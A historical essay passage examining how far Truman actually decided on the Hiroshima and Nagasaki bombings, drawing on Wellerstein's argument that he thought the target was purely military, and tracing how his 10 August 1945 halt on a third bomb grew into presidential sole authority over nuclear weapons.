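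Groves's memory of the order was poor. He recalled its date as "on or about August 4th" and seems to have thought that Marshall had signed it. He also had a motive for saying that Truman had decided and the Army had followed its usual procedure, since nobody could then accuse him of having taken too much on himself. Still, the surviving documents support his main point, that the Army handled the order much as it would have handled one for an ordinary air raid, which presidents did not normally sign. But Groves had drafted this order himself, and he could have asked for the president's written approval of a weapon that nobody had ever used.

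### The telegram of 24 July

Truman did see one paper about the schedule, a telegram from George Harrison in Washington that Stimson showed him on 24 July. Harrison wrote, "First one of tested type should be ready at Pacific base about 6 August." He expected the second about 24 August and more from September. According to Stimson's diary, Truman said that this was just what he wanted and that it gave him his cue for the warning to Japan.

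Harrison's dates covered only bombs "of tested type". Los Alamos had tested only the plutonium bomb, so the dates did not include Little Boy, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed this would expect only one bomb in early August and then a gap of about eighteen days.

Stimson's diary doesn't help, because he described the telegram as "giving the dates of the operations", as if it covered the whole plan. Truman could have worked out the truth if he had remembered Groves's paper of 23 April, which described two kinds of bomb and predicted that both would be ready in August, the gun type on about the 1st. But he had read it hurriedly three months earlier.

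Wellerstein considers it unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession. Truman's journal entry of 25 July, in which he wrote that "this weapon" would be used by 10 August, does not settle the question. If he misunderstood, he would have had no reason to ask for a pause after the first bomb, because he would have thought the schedule already included one.

### Who chose 9 August?

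Groves and his staff had planned from the start to use more than one bomb. In July, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of Little Boy and making about half a dozen implosion bombs from it. Groves refused. In a letter of 19 July, quoted in Wellerstein's essay, he told Oppenheimer that they had to drop the first Little Boy, the first Fat Man "and probably a second one", and might need three Fat Men. The letter is better evidence of what he expected than his later claim that he had believed since December 1944 that two bombs would end the war.

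The second attack was originally due on 11 August, but forecasters then predicted good weather for the 9th, followed by five bad days. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief that two bombs* (2026), Groves recalls that the scientists thought moving the attack forward by two days would add considerable uncertainty. "I decided, however, that we should take the chance," he writes. He wanted the second blow to come before the Japanese could recover from the first, as did Admiral Purnell, a member of the Military Policy Committee who was now on Tinian, the island from which the bombers flew.

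Groves liked to take credit, and in the Freed interview he said only that the second bomb went early because the material was ready sooner. That is compatible with the weather explanation, since the crew needed both a finished bomb and clear weather. Groves did not control everything from Washington. Just before take-off, the crew found hundreds of gallons of fuel trapped in a tank by a faulty pump. Farrell, on Tinian, decided to send the plane anyway, after LeMay had judged the weather good enough. Over Nagasaki, Commander Frederick Ashworth, the Navy officer in charge of the bomb, took responsibility for a radar drop, against orders, because there was fuel for only one run. But at the last moment the bombardier found a gap in the clouds and aimed by eye.

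The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the idea of two attacks within a week to "Truman and his advisors". This is correct for Groves and Purnell, but there is little sign that Truman knew the timetable. According to *Was Nagasaki 'Necessary' or a War Crime, 80 Years Ago Today?* (2025), authority for the second attack passed to Groves while Truman was at sea, and Groves later boasted, "I didn't have to have the president press the button on this affair." The boast fits the evidence, but the voyage made no difference because Groves's staff and the air commanders had held that authority since 25 July.

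Truman was back in Washington before the second attack. At 10:45 a.m. on 8 August, about three hours before the plane left Tinian, he met Stimson, who described the destruction of Hiroshima. Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" he bore. According to Burr's summary, they also discussed how to bring about Japan's surrender, postwar laws on atomic energy and the Smyth Report, but not the second bomb.

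The historians Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if it had kept tight control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. They think Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. The historian Robert Maddox counters that the second bomb was necessary because Japanese hardliners could otherwise have explained away the first. Tighter control would have saved Nagasaki only if someone in Washington had wanted to wait. Stimson had approved the words "as soon as made ready", and neither he nor Truman is known to have asked for a delay on 8 August. But requiring the president's approval for each bomb would at least have forced them to discuss the second one.

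## Did Truman decide to use the bomb?

Truman always said that the decision was his. In December 1945 he drafted a speech for the Gridiron Club, a society of Washington journalists, in which he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam. He wrote that he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully" but that "the President had to decide." The draft is among Wellerstein's documents. Many historians doubt this account, partly because Truman never approved the strike order in writing. They also disagree about what counts as a decision, whether he had real alternatives and, more recently, whether he knew that Hiroshima was a city.

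### Stimson's defence

By 1946 critics were asking whether the bombings had been necessary. The government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or a planned invasion. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*, James Conant urged Stimson to answer the critics. Messer (1995), in *New Evidence on Truman's Decision*, first published in 1985, adds that Truman pressed him to "set the record straight", and that Stimson particularly wanted to satisfy educators and historians. Stimson responded with an article in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. History News Network's *Why Americans Have Been Duped over the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, a hostile account, says "Truman fixers" wrote it. Whoever drafted it, Stimson signed it and supplied extracts from his diary.

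Stimson argued that Japan still had about five million troops and had shown no sign of accepting unconditional surrender. He thought an invasion might have lasted until late 1946 and caused over a million American casualties. He believed the emperor and his advisers would surrender only after "a tremendous shock", which the bomb could provide. The Interim Committee had "carefully considered" a detailed warning and a demonstration, but had rejected both as impractical. Stimson therefore called destroying the two cities "our least abhorrent choice". He wrote that the final responsibility was the president's, and Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* quotes him as saying that "the ultimate responsibility for the recommendation" was his own.

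Some of this is doubtful. Burr notes that in June 1945 General Lincoln, the Army planner, had derided an estimate of 500,000 casualties, half of Stimson's figure. "Carefully considered" is an overstatement, since the committee discussed a demonstration mainly over lunch. Malloy's *Four Days in May* argues that Stimson and other defenders described a stark choice between the bomb and an invasion only after the war. It also quotes Stimson's admission in February 1945 that he had never studied the Pacific campaign as he had the war in Europe.

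Stimson also wrote in the article that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that atomic energy "should not be used in war". If that is true, officials discussed how to use the bomb but not whether to use it, which undermines the idea that they weighed the choice.

Later defenders of the bombing make arguments that do not depend on Stimson's account of the deliberations. Robert Maddox, in American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*, argues that Truman, as commander in chief, had a duty to his troops that people judging him decades later do not share. Richard Frank, who studied intercepted Japanese messages, thinks Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender on terms the Allies could accept. Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* describes the 1961 position of Herbert Feis, who wrote the first scholarly study based on extensive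 archival research. Feis thought the war would have ended within months without the bomb, but also that Truman's advisers sincerely expected it to save "probably tens of thousands" of American lives and were right to use it.

These arguments are about whether the bombing was justified, which is a separate question from whether Truman decided on it. A president could be right or wrong to use a weapon, however much he had thought about it.

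### A choice about Moscow

Gar Alperovitz accepted that Truman made a real choice but gave a different reason for it. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), he argued that Truman used the bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union. In Walker's summary, Truman put off a confrontation over eastern Europe until he had the weapon, and then hoped to end the war before Soviet troops took Manchuria. Alperovitz thought this explained why the administration did not soften its surrender terms, pursue Japan's peace feelers or wait for the Soviet attack.

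Some of the best evidence for Alperovitz's argument appeared after his book. In 1979 Truman's handwritten journal from Potsdam turned up at the Truman Library, misfiled among his press secretary's family papers. On 17 July 1945, after Stalin confirmed that he would enter the war in mid-August, Truman wrote, "Fini Japs when that comes about." Messer calls the implications "devastating" for the official defence, because if Truman expected the Soviet attack to finish Japan, he could not have thought the bomb was the only alternative to an invasion.

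But the next day Truman wrote to his wife that the war would now end "a year sooner", which suggests he had been expecting a long one. In his journal the same day, he predicted that Japan would give up before the Russians came in, once "Manhattan appears over their homeland". Walker considers the papers fascinating but inconclusive, and that seems right. They show that Truman linked both the bomb and the Soviet attack to the end of the war, but not that he compared them as two ways of ending it and chose one.

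Burr groups Martin Sherwin with Alperovitz because both wrote that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare". But Sherwin thought the main motive was to end the war quickly and that diplomatic advantage was secondary. He also found that senior officials never seriously questioned whether they would use the bomb if it worked, which puts him closer to Barton Bernstein than to Alperovitz on that point.

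### An assumption nobody questioned

Bernstein (1995) argues in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* that Truman inherited a belief, shared by everyone around him, that the United States would use the bomb when it was ready. He points out that officials' memoranda often discussed what would happen "after it is used" or "when it is used", and never "if it is used". Roosevelt expressed doubts only twice in almost four years. Once, in September 1944, four days after meeting Churchill at Hyde Park, he wondered aloud to Vannevar Bush and a British diplomat whether to drop the bomb on Japan or to demonstrate it in America and use it as a threat. Bush thought so little of the remark that he left it out of his record of the meeting and added it to another memorandum a day later.

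By then the Air Force was forming the unit that would drop the bomb. Bernstein finds only one high-ranking official in Washington, Robert Patterson, who asked after Germany's surrender whether the change of enemy affected the plan.

The project's spending, most of it hidden from Congress, also made it hard to stop. A War Department report predicted that if the bomb failed, Congress would not "investigate anything else". Bernstein thinks Truman was even more exposed to this pressure than Roosevelt and "never questioned" the assumption.

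In an earlier article, which Walker summarises, Bernstein examined five alternatives to the bomb: waiting for the Soviet attack, demonstrating the bomb, softening the surrender terms, following up the peace feelers, and relying on conventional weapons alone. Officials saw each one as less attractive or riskier than the bomb. Bernstein thinks other tactics could probably have ended the war by November 1945. But neither Truman nor Byrnes wanted to avoid using the bomb, so they had no reason to look for an alternative. Bernstein regards the hope of intimidating Moscow as "a bonus" rather than the reason for using the bomb.

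This explains the surviving records better than Alperovitz's theory does. If Truman had rejected other ways of ending the war because they would not impress Stalin, Stimson's long and frank diary should contain some trace of that reasoning. Stimson wrote a great deal in it about the bomb's value against the Soviet Union, but he seems to have treated its use on Japan as settled.

### What counts as a decision?

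Groves described Truman's part as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans", a remark quoted in Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*. The biographer Robert Norris calls it a decision "not to override previous plans". Groves also compared Truman to "a little boy on a toboggan". Messer objects that Truman was still the only person with the final say on whether, when and how to use the bomb.

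Groves and Messer disagree less than they seem to. Groves's description of a decision "not to upset" the plan implies that Truman could have stopped it. Truman therefore decided to use the bomb in the sense that he had the power to stop it and let it go ahead. The evidence that he compared alternatives and chose one is poor. The closest thing to a discussion of alternatives was the White House meeting of 18 June, and its minutes do not mention the bomb.

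The first definition is reasonable, since executives approve most things by not objecting. But not objecting to a plan counts as approving it only if the executive knows roughly what the plan is. If Truman thought the target was a military base, he did not approve an attack on the centre of a city.

### The Potsdam journal

Wellerstein argues that Truman thought this. He set out the idea in a peer-reviewed chapter, *The Kyoto Misconception* (2020), and developed it in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). He believes Truman probably did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, two days after the attack, and did not expect a second bomb so soon.

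His argument starts from Truman's journal entry of 25 July. Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb on "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not on "women and children", and that the United States could not drop it "on the old capital or the new", meaning Kyoto and Tokyo. "He & I are in accord," Truman wrote of Stimson. He added, "The target will be a purely military one," but none of the four cities in the strike order fits that description.

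Stimson's diary entry for 24 July almost certainly describes the same conversation. According to Stimson, Truman agreed emphatically with the argument about Kyoto and the Russians. Each man thought the other agreed with him, but Stimson did not mention women and children or a purely military target in his passage about Kyoto, and Truman did not mention the Russians in his passage about the targets.

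Wellerstein concludes that Truman mistook a choice between two cities for one between a city and a military base. He thinks Stimson caused the confusion by stressing Kyoto's civilian character and Hiroshima's military importance. Stimson's diary does not record him making that contrast on 24 July, so Wellerstein is inferring this part. The inference is reasonable, because Arthur Compton remembered Stimson describing Kyoto as a purely civilian city, and anyone who heard that would have assumed the other targets were not.

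In an interview with Thomas (2026, *Q&A*), Wellerstein said he had reached his conclusion by going through every documented contact Truman had with the planning for the bomb. He refused to assume that there were other briefings just because they would make sense in retrospect. He said he had found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the strike order, although most historians assume he did.

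### The statements of August 1945

Truman's first public statement on the bomb is little help in judging what he believed. The White House announcement of 6 August called Hiroshima "an important Japanese Army base" (quoted in Consortium News) and did not indicate that it was a city. But Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T and a friend of Stimson's, had written most of the statement for the Interim Committee. Truman saw the final version but did not add or remove anything, according to Wellerstein's *A "purely military" target?* (2018).

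His radio address on the evening of 9 August is more useful because he helped to write it. By his own account, he wrote the first draft on the ship home from Potsdam, discussed it with Byrnes, Leahy and several aides, and rewrote it four times. Wellerstein found five drafts in the papers of one of the aides, the speechwriter Samuel Rosenman:

| Version | How it describes the attack on Hiroshima | Other changes |
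|---|---|---|
| First draft | No description, but someone has written "Why we dropped bomb on Hiroshima" by hand | Mentions the bomb only briefly |
| Second draft | "Purely a military base", chosen to spare "women and children and innocent civilians" | Refers by mistake to "bombs" on Hiroshima |
| Third draft | Still "purely a military base" | Corrects "bombs" and adds the Soviet declaration of war |
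| Fourth draft | Unchanged | Moves the passages on the bomb towards the end |
| Fifth draft | Still "purely" military | Adds reasons for building and using the bomb |
| Broadcast | "A military base", chosen to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible" | Softens the claim about civilians |

The words "purely" and "women and children" both appear in the journal, while the Target Committee had not insisted on a military target, so Wellerstein suspects that Truman contributed to the new passage. He connects the later softening with the morning of 8 August, when Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. American newspapers were also reporting the scale of the destruction, and one reported 200,000 dead, which was too high. After that, Truman could not have gone on believing that Hiroshima was purely a military base.

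The drafts do not fit this chronology perfectly. The fifth draft still contains the word "purely", but the reasons added in it came largely from a letter that Archibald MacLeish, the assistant secretary of state, wrote on 8 August, so it was finished after he sent that letter. An aide may have inserted MacLeish's material without revising the rest, but Truman or his staff kept the phrase for some time after Truman had probably seen the photograph.

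On Wellerstein's own account, Truman knew by the evening of 9 August that Hiroshima was a city, yet he told the country in his broadcast that it was "a military base". He also warned that thousands of civilians would die if the United States had to bomb Japan's war industries, as if this had not already happened. The broadcast shows that he was willing to describe a destroyed city as a base when he had reason to know this was misleading, but it does not show what he believed in July.

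### Self-deception, or a record for posterity

Some writers think Truman knew all along that Hiroshima was not a "military base." *Never, never waste a minute on regret. It's a waste of time* argues that he knew the description fit Hiroshima no better than Seattle, and that most of the city's people were civilians. On this reading, the phrase was propaganda.

What Truman's advisers had told him gives this some support. Stimson wrote in the first sentence of his April memorandum that one bomb "could destroy a whole city". When Stimson worried on 6 June that the fire raids would leave no suitable target for the bomb, Truman said he understood, which makes little sense unless the target was a city. On 21 July Truman heard Groves's full report on the Trinity test, and at Potsdam he described the weapon as "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world". He should have realised that it would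 destroy far more than a base.

The journal is harder to explain as propaganda, because Truman was not writing it for the public in 1945. He could have been writing for later readers, but he probably would not have left a false record for them in his press secretary's papers, where nobody noticed it for more than thirty years. Wellerstein himself points out that Truman did not normally keep a diary and may have kept this one as raw material for speeches. If an aide took "purely" and "women and children" from the journal, the drafts are not separate evidence of what Truman believed in August.

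Self-deception is a more serious alternative explanation. Bernstein writes that the members of the Interim Committee endorsed terror bombing "without bluntly acknowledging it to themselves", and that Stimson took refuge in the idea that the Air Force was attempting precision bombing. Truman could have done the same. He knew what the bomb could do and did not like the thought of killing children, so he may have accepted the word "military" from Stimson without asking what it covered.

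On 9 August, Truman wrote to Senator Richard Russell that he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and would not do it unless it became absolutely necessary, although American bombers had by then destroyed two cities. Wellerstein would take this as a sign that Truman had not yet grasped the facts, but he may equally have known them and been avoiding them.

The difference between misunderstanding and self-deception may be smaller than it sounds. In the interview with Thomas, Wellerstein says that people's knowledge often consists of half-understandings and confusion, and that it seems obvious only in retrospect that they knew something. This is probably the best description of Truman in July 1945. He had heard that the bomb could destroy a city and that the target was military, but there is no sign that he ever connected the two. The evidence supports this better than the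 stronger claim that he believed Hiroshima was only a military base.

### What reviewers made of it

The book has been well received. It won a $5,000 prize, which the Truman Library Institute announced in *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026). Wellerstein's website quotes praise from *The Economist*, the *Times Literary Supplement* and the strategist Lawrence Freedman, though an author naturally chooses favourable extracts.

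In his review *The Burden of the Bomb*, John Lauder, a retired CIA official, finds a "strong case" that Truman thought he was sparing civilians. Borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Warner Schilling, Lauder says that Truman was "deciding without actually choosing". Schilling argued that presidents make the smallest decision they can to keep their options open. That describes Truman only partly, because by doing nothing in July 1945 he left the timing of both attacks to other people. Lauder also writes that Truman assented to the target list, which goes further than the evidence.

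In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross, who is writing a dissertation on atomic scientists, calls Wellerstein's argument "novel and compelling". His main criticism is that the chapters on 1945 to 1950 are thinner than the rest. He accepts that Truman was not knowingly deceiving anyone when he described Hiroshima as "a military base". Truman may have believed this before the attack, but it is hard to accept that he still did when he used those words in his broadcast of 9 August.

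The most direct criticism came earlier, in Mattias Eken's review of the 2020 chapter for USSO's *Book Review*. Eken thought the chapter dealt more with Truman's general attitude to the bomb than with what the evidence shows he knew about Hiroshima, though he conceded that officials left much of their early thinking about the bomb unspoken. His objection still has some force, because only the journal and the drafts bear closely on what Truman thought Hiroshima was, and both can be read in more than one way. Wellerstein admits this, writing of his own case, "Is this conclusive? Not at all!"

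A British embassy telegram of 14 August complicates the idea that the truth about Hiroshima turned Truman against the bomb. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the telegram portrays him weighing a third atomic attack hours before Japan's surrender reached him. He may have been horrified by the first two attacks, but evidently not enough to rule out another.

### Who was responsible?

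If Truman weighed the alternatives, as he and Stimson claimed, he deserves most of the credit or blame for the result. He looks worst in Alperovitz's account, in which he killed tens of thousands of people partly to gain an advantage over Moscow, even though he believed the war would soon end anyway. Bernstein spreads the responsibility among Roosevelt, Truman and their advisers, none of whom stopped to ask whether they should use the weapon.

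Wellerstein's account makes Truman less guilty of intending to kill civilians but more guilty of negligence. John Horgan, a science writer and colleague of Wellerstein's, argues in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (2026) that a meaningful choice requires some knowledge of one's circumstances, which Truman often lacked. He quotes Wellerstein's view that the bombings came from "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and a shared assumption that the United States would use the weapon. But Truman's ignorance is a weak excuse, because he could have found out what Hiroshima was by asking Stimson, who was with him at Potsdam.

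On this reading, his advisers also bear more of the blame. Stimson knew that the committee had recommended a target surrounded by workers' houses, and Groves knew that the airmen would aim for the city centre. If Truman misunderstood them, neither man is known to have corrected him. Truman would be more at fault if he deceived himself than if he was mistaken, because he would have had the facts and avoided them.

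### What could settle the question?

The most useful new evidence would be a note from July 1945 showing what Truman heard about Hiroshima. A copy of the target descriptions with his handwriting on it would seriously weaken Wellerstein's theory, as would a record of Marshall or Byrnes telling him the city's population. A sixth draft of the radio address, with a dated correction in Truman's hand removing "purely", would considerably strengthen the theory. It would also be useful to know who wrote "Why we dropped bomb on Hiroshima" on the first draft, which Wellerstein has been unable to determine.

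New documents could still surface. Truman's journal lay misfiled until 1979, and his letters to his wife from Potsdam, which historians had presumed destroyed, were found among her papers in 1983. Both discoveries gave historians more to argue about. Wellerstein doubts that anyone will have the final word. A new document would have to be unusually explicit to settle the question, because evidence that a paper reached Truman's desk would not prove that he read it.

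## How did the president come to hold sole authority over nuclear weapons?

Truman decided to hold back the third atomic bomb, though historians may never agree on whether he decided to use the first two. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he reserved any further use of the bomb for himself. Over the next seven years, this instruction became sole authority, the American practice by which only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, without needing anyone else's consent.

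### The halt of 10 August

Under the open-ended strike order, the commanders in the Pacific could have dropped a third bomb without asking Washington again. In a memorandum of 10 August, Groves (1945) told Marshall that this bomb, an implosion weapon, could be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, instead of after 24 August as he had expected. The project had gained four days in manufacture and expected to ship the final components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August.

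Marshall wrote his answer on the memorandum by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." The wording comes from the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023). *President and the Bomb* misquotes "over Japan" as "upon Japan", which doesn't change the meaning.

Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet that day he had ordered a halt to the atomic attacks. Truman said that killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible" to think about, and that he disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

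Marshall's note and Wallace's diary describe slightly different orders. Marshall required Truman's permission for the next bomb, whereas Wallace heard that Truman had stopped the bombing altogether. The two orders had the same effect for as long as Truman withheld permission.

The order of events is also uncertain. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes Marshall's reply as immediate. *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* (Wellerstein, 2020) says that Truman responded as soon as he heard Groves's new date, and that the cabinet met in the morning. But in the notes to his book's documents, Wellerstein says the cabinet met in the afternoon and that it is unclear exactly when Marshall saw the memorandum and answered it. Truman may have ordered a stop because he learned that a third bomb was only a week away, or he may already have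 given the order, which Marshall passed on when he received Groves's memorandum. The editor's note at the National Security Archive says only that Marshall was following Truman's instructions.

### Groves's claim to the credit

Groves later said that he had held back the third bomb. By his account, which the George C. Marshall Foundation summarises, he handed Marshall the memorandum in person and recommended delaying the shipment to give Japan time to surrender. They agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. Japan had sent no word by then, and Groves could reach neither Stimson nor Marshall. He spoke to General Handy, but neither man felt he had the authority to delay any longer. Groves told Handy that he would exceed his instructions and ship nothing until he had seen Marshall. Some days later, Marshall told Groves how glad he was that he had done so.

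Part of this is true. A reader's comment on Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* (2009) quotes a letter from Groves to General Farrell, which says that Groves and Marshall had spoken on the morning of 11 August and had decided to send no more material to the Pacific until the question of Japan's surrender was settled. Groves telephoned Oppenheimer the same day and told him not to ship the plutonium core. Warbird Forum's *Cowboy* retells a story from the historian Stanley Goldberg in which Oppenheimer stopped a scientist who was supervising the loading of the core onto a truck at Los Alamos, and said that no more shipments could leave without an explicit order from Truman.

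Groves's claim that he exceeded his instructions by holding back the bomb is doubtful. His letter to Farrell, as quoted, sets no deadline of noon on 13 August, and if the shipments were to wait until the surrender question was settled, he had no instructions to exceed. On 13 August one of his own staff told one of Marshall's that the bomb was "ready to be shipped—waiting on order now", which means it would stay where it was unless someone ordered it sent. The Marshall Foundation's archivist is also puzzled by the account. She notes that Marshall was at the White House that morning with a full calendar, and thinks there must be more to the story.

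Groves also recommended no delay in his memorandum. According to the same comment on Airminded, he wrote to General Arnold that day suggesting Tokyo as an additional target. Wellerstein concludes that Groves was doing everything he could to get the next bomb ready and was one of several generals trying to increase the pressure to use it. Groves helped carry out a hold on shipments, but there is no good evidence that the hold was his idea.

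### Why Truman stopped

Truman's stated reason was horror at the deaths. Barton Bernstein, whom the National Security Archive cites, reads the remark about "all those kids" as a belated recognition that the bomb killed on a huge scale and that the target had not been purely military. Wallace wrote the remark down the same day and had no obvious reason to invent it. But if Truman was horrified, it was by the atomic bomb in particular, because he did not stop the fire raids, which had killed a great many children in Tokyo alone. Wellerstein points out on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that huge B-29 raids continued until Japan announced its surrender.

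Japan's offer to surrender reached Washington on the day of the halt. Some historians think Truman feared that a third bomb would disrupt the end of the war instead of hastening it. The offer explains the timing better than horror does, because Truman had seen the photograph of Hiroshima on 8 August and had not ordered a halt then. He also gave up very little by halting, since the third bomb would not be ready for a week and he could change his mind at any point.

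Wellerstein thinks that, whichever motive was stronger, Truman was trying to regain control. He had allowed the military, "perhaps without realizing it", to think it was entirely in charge of how to use the bombs. This fits Marshall's note, which set no end date and did not mention the negotiations. It also fits Truman's decision to keep the bombs away from the armed forces after the war, when there was no surrender to protect. Japan's offer probably made him act on 10 August, but it can't explain why he kept the rule for the rest of his presidency.

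### Four days of waiting

Japan offered to accept the Potsdam Declaration only if it did not prejudice the emperor's "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler. The American reply, which Byrnes signed, placed the emperor under the authority of an Allied supreme commander and neither accepted nor plainly rejected the condition. Japan's cabinet was still deadlocked over it on 13 August. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that Japan might have surrendered on 11 or 12 August if the reply had provided for a constitutional monarchy.

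American commanders used the delay to press for another bomb. On 10 August, General Spaatz telegraphed Washington to "strongly recommend" Tokyo as the next target. He admitted that a bomb would do more damage to an intact city but thought the psychological effect on the government mattered more. General LeMay asked for facilities to assemble atomic bombs on Okinawa, much closer to Japan. On 13 August, Stimson suggested that shipments to the Pacific should perhaps resume.

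That afternoon General John Hull, a senior war planner on Marshall's staff, telephoned Colonel L. E. Seeman, one of Groves's assistants, to ask how many bombs he could count on. *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) prints the transcript. Seeman expected three by the end of September, with a possible fourth, and probably three more in October. Hull said that if they had another bomb, "today would be a good day to drop it." He wondered whether to keep dropping each bomb as it arrived or to save them up and "pour them all on in a reasonably short time" to support the invasion. He imagined destroying a Japanese division or a communications centre two or three days before American troops came ashore. Seeman worried about aim and duds, and he thought that people could measure the danger on the ground within 48 hours.

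Neither man discussed whether Truman would agree. They could plan for more bombs without disobeying his order, but the conversation shows that the halt had done little to change the Army's expectations. Not everyone in the Army thought more bombs would help. On 12 August its intelligence staff had estimated that if Japan fought on, atomic bombs would "not have a decisive effect in the next 30 days".

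On 14 August, Spaatz asked again, with "utmost urgency", for the third bomb to be sent to Tinian and dropped on Tokyo. By then Truman was close to agreeing. At about midday, according to Unredacted, he told John Balfour, the minister at the British embassy, with regret that there was "no alternative but to order an atomic bomb to be dropped on Tokyo." These words come from Balfour's telegram to London, which reported what Truman said rather than quoting him directly. Wellerstein quotes the same words but places the talk in the afternoon and has Truman speaking to the ambassador.

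The phrase "no alternative" in the telegram means that Truman had nearly made up his mind. But he had not given the order, and Groves was told to expect a decision the next day. Truman may not have known that the bomb was still about a week from use. His choice of Tokyo is even more surprising, because he had ruled it out in his July journal. Spaatz had been recommending Tokyo for four days, so the generals' pressure may have reached Truman. Japan's surrender arrived within hours.

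### From an instruction to a rule

The halt applied only to the war with Japan. When the war ended, no law or policy specified who could order an atomic attack. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that became the Strategic Air Command, wrote that somebody at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the time and the targets.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to make and keep the bombs. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required. The Act did not specify who could authorise their use, but civilian custody gave Truman control in practice because the military could not use bombs it did not possess.

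The armed forces repeatedly asked for custody of the bombs so that they would be ready in an emergency, which led to what historians call the custody dispute. In July 1948 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded Truman's answer in his diary: the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people, and not for military uses". Truman never let the military have more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam starting in 1951, during the Korean War.

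In May 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall asked for a formal answer on who had the authority to use atomic weapons. He did not know whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could act "on their own initiative" or whether the government would reserve the decision for the president or some other official. He wanted this made clear so that nobody would hesitate after a sudden attack. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it.

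The National Security Council replied in September 1948 with a paper, NSC-30. It recommended against any automatic policy on using the bomb, since so much would depend on the circumstances, and left the decision to be made "by the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required." *President and the Bomb* describes this as apparently the first formal statement of the rule that the president decides.

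Two years later the White House wrongly claimed that this rule was law. On 30 November 1950, after Truman's press conference on Korea had alarmed the British, his staff issued a clarification saying that, "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". They had presumably read too much into the Atomic Energy Act, under which only the president could transfer bombs to the armed forces. The mistake made little practical difference at the time, because the armed forces had no complete bombs to use without him.

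The president's authority over the use of nuclear weapons mattered more once the military held them. In September 1952 Truman approved an agreement, drawn up by his defence officials, that gave the Defense Department custody of the atomic weapons stored abroad and of as many at home as it needed for readiness. The president still decided whether to use them. If he chose to, he would authorise the secretary of defense to do so, on whatever conditions he set.

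Eisenhower went much further. Newer weapons were sealed with the nuclear material inside, which made it impractical for civilians to keep it separately, and planners expected much less warning of a war. When he left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. He also approved advance delegation, which allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies as though the president had already given the order. The authority was still legally his, but in practice a general in such an emergency would have had some of the freedom that Spaatz had in July 1945.

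### No second consent

Truman made the rule to stop the military from using the bomb without his approval, and he gave little sign of worrying that a president might be too willing to use it. The government could have barred anyone below the president from ordering an attack and still required the president to get the agreement of the secretary of defense, a committee or the leaders of Congress. In the Soviet Union, for example, the Politburo held the authority as a group.

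The requirements for anyone else's consent disappeared. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948, eight months before NSC-30. Under the 1952 agreement, the secretary of defense only received the president's authority and passed it on, although many people now believe he must confirm a launch order. In 1945, the strike order had at least carried the approval of two men, Stimson and Marshall. The later arrangement made it clearer who was responsible and required only the president's approval.

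Requiring a second person's consent might not have saved Hiroshima, because that requirement helps only if the person knows what they are approving and is willing to refuse. Britain's consent was required, and Britain gave it without conditions. Stimson and Marshall both had doubts but approved the order anyway.

### The argument today

Royall's point about delay is still the main argument for sole authority. If missiles were on their way, a president might have only minutes to respond, and a committee could not meet in time. Defenders also argue that the rule keeps the weapons under the control of an elected civilian, as Truman intended. They add that an enemy would take American threats less seriously if several people had to agree to carry them out.

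The need for speed is a strong argument for sole authority over retaliation, but a much weaker one for a first strike, when the president chooses the moment. Truman did not have to decide within minutes in August 1945. Four days passed between his remarks "too horrible" and "no alternative", and he would have had time to consult anyone he liked.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate) follows this distinction. It would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first without Congress's approval, but would let him retaliate. Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition for the bill, argues that a nuclear first strike would start a full-scale war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Defenders of sole authority also cite the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. Truman's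 government did not rely on that argument, which *President and the Bomb* dates to a later period.

The case against sole authority also rests on doubts about individual presidents. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war in Iran has increased the nuclear risk, because Donald Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use the weapons unwisely. Their appeal to senior officials as well as to Congress shows how few formal checks there are. Officers may refuse an order they believe is illegal, but nobody can be sure they would. Relying on them would also mean trusting the military to restrain the president, which is the reverse of what Truman intended.

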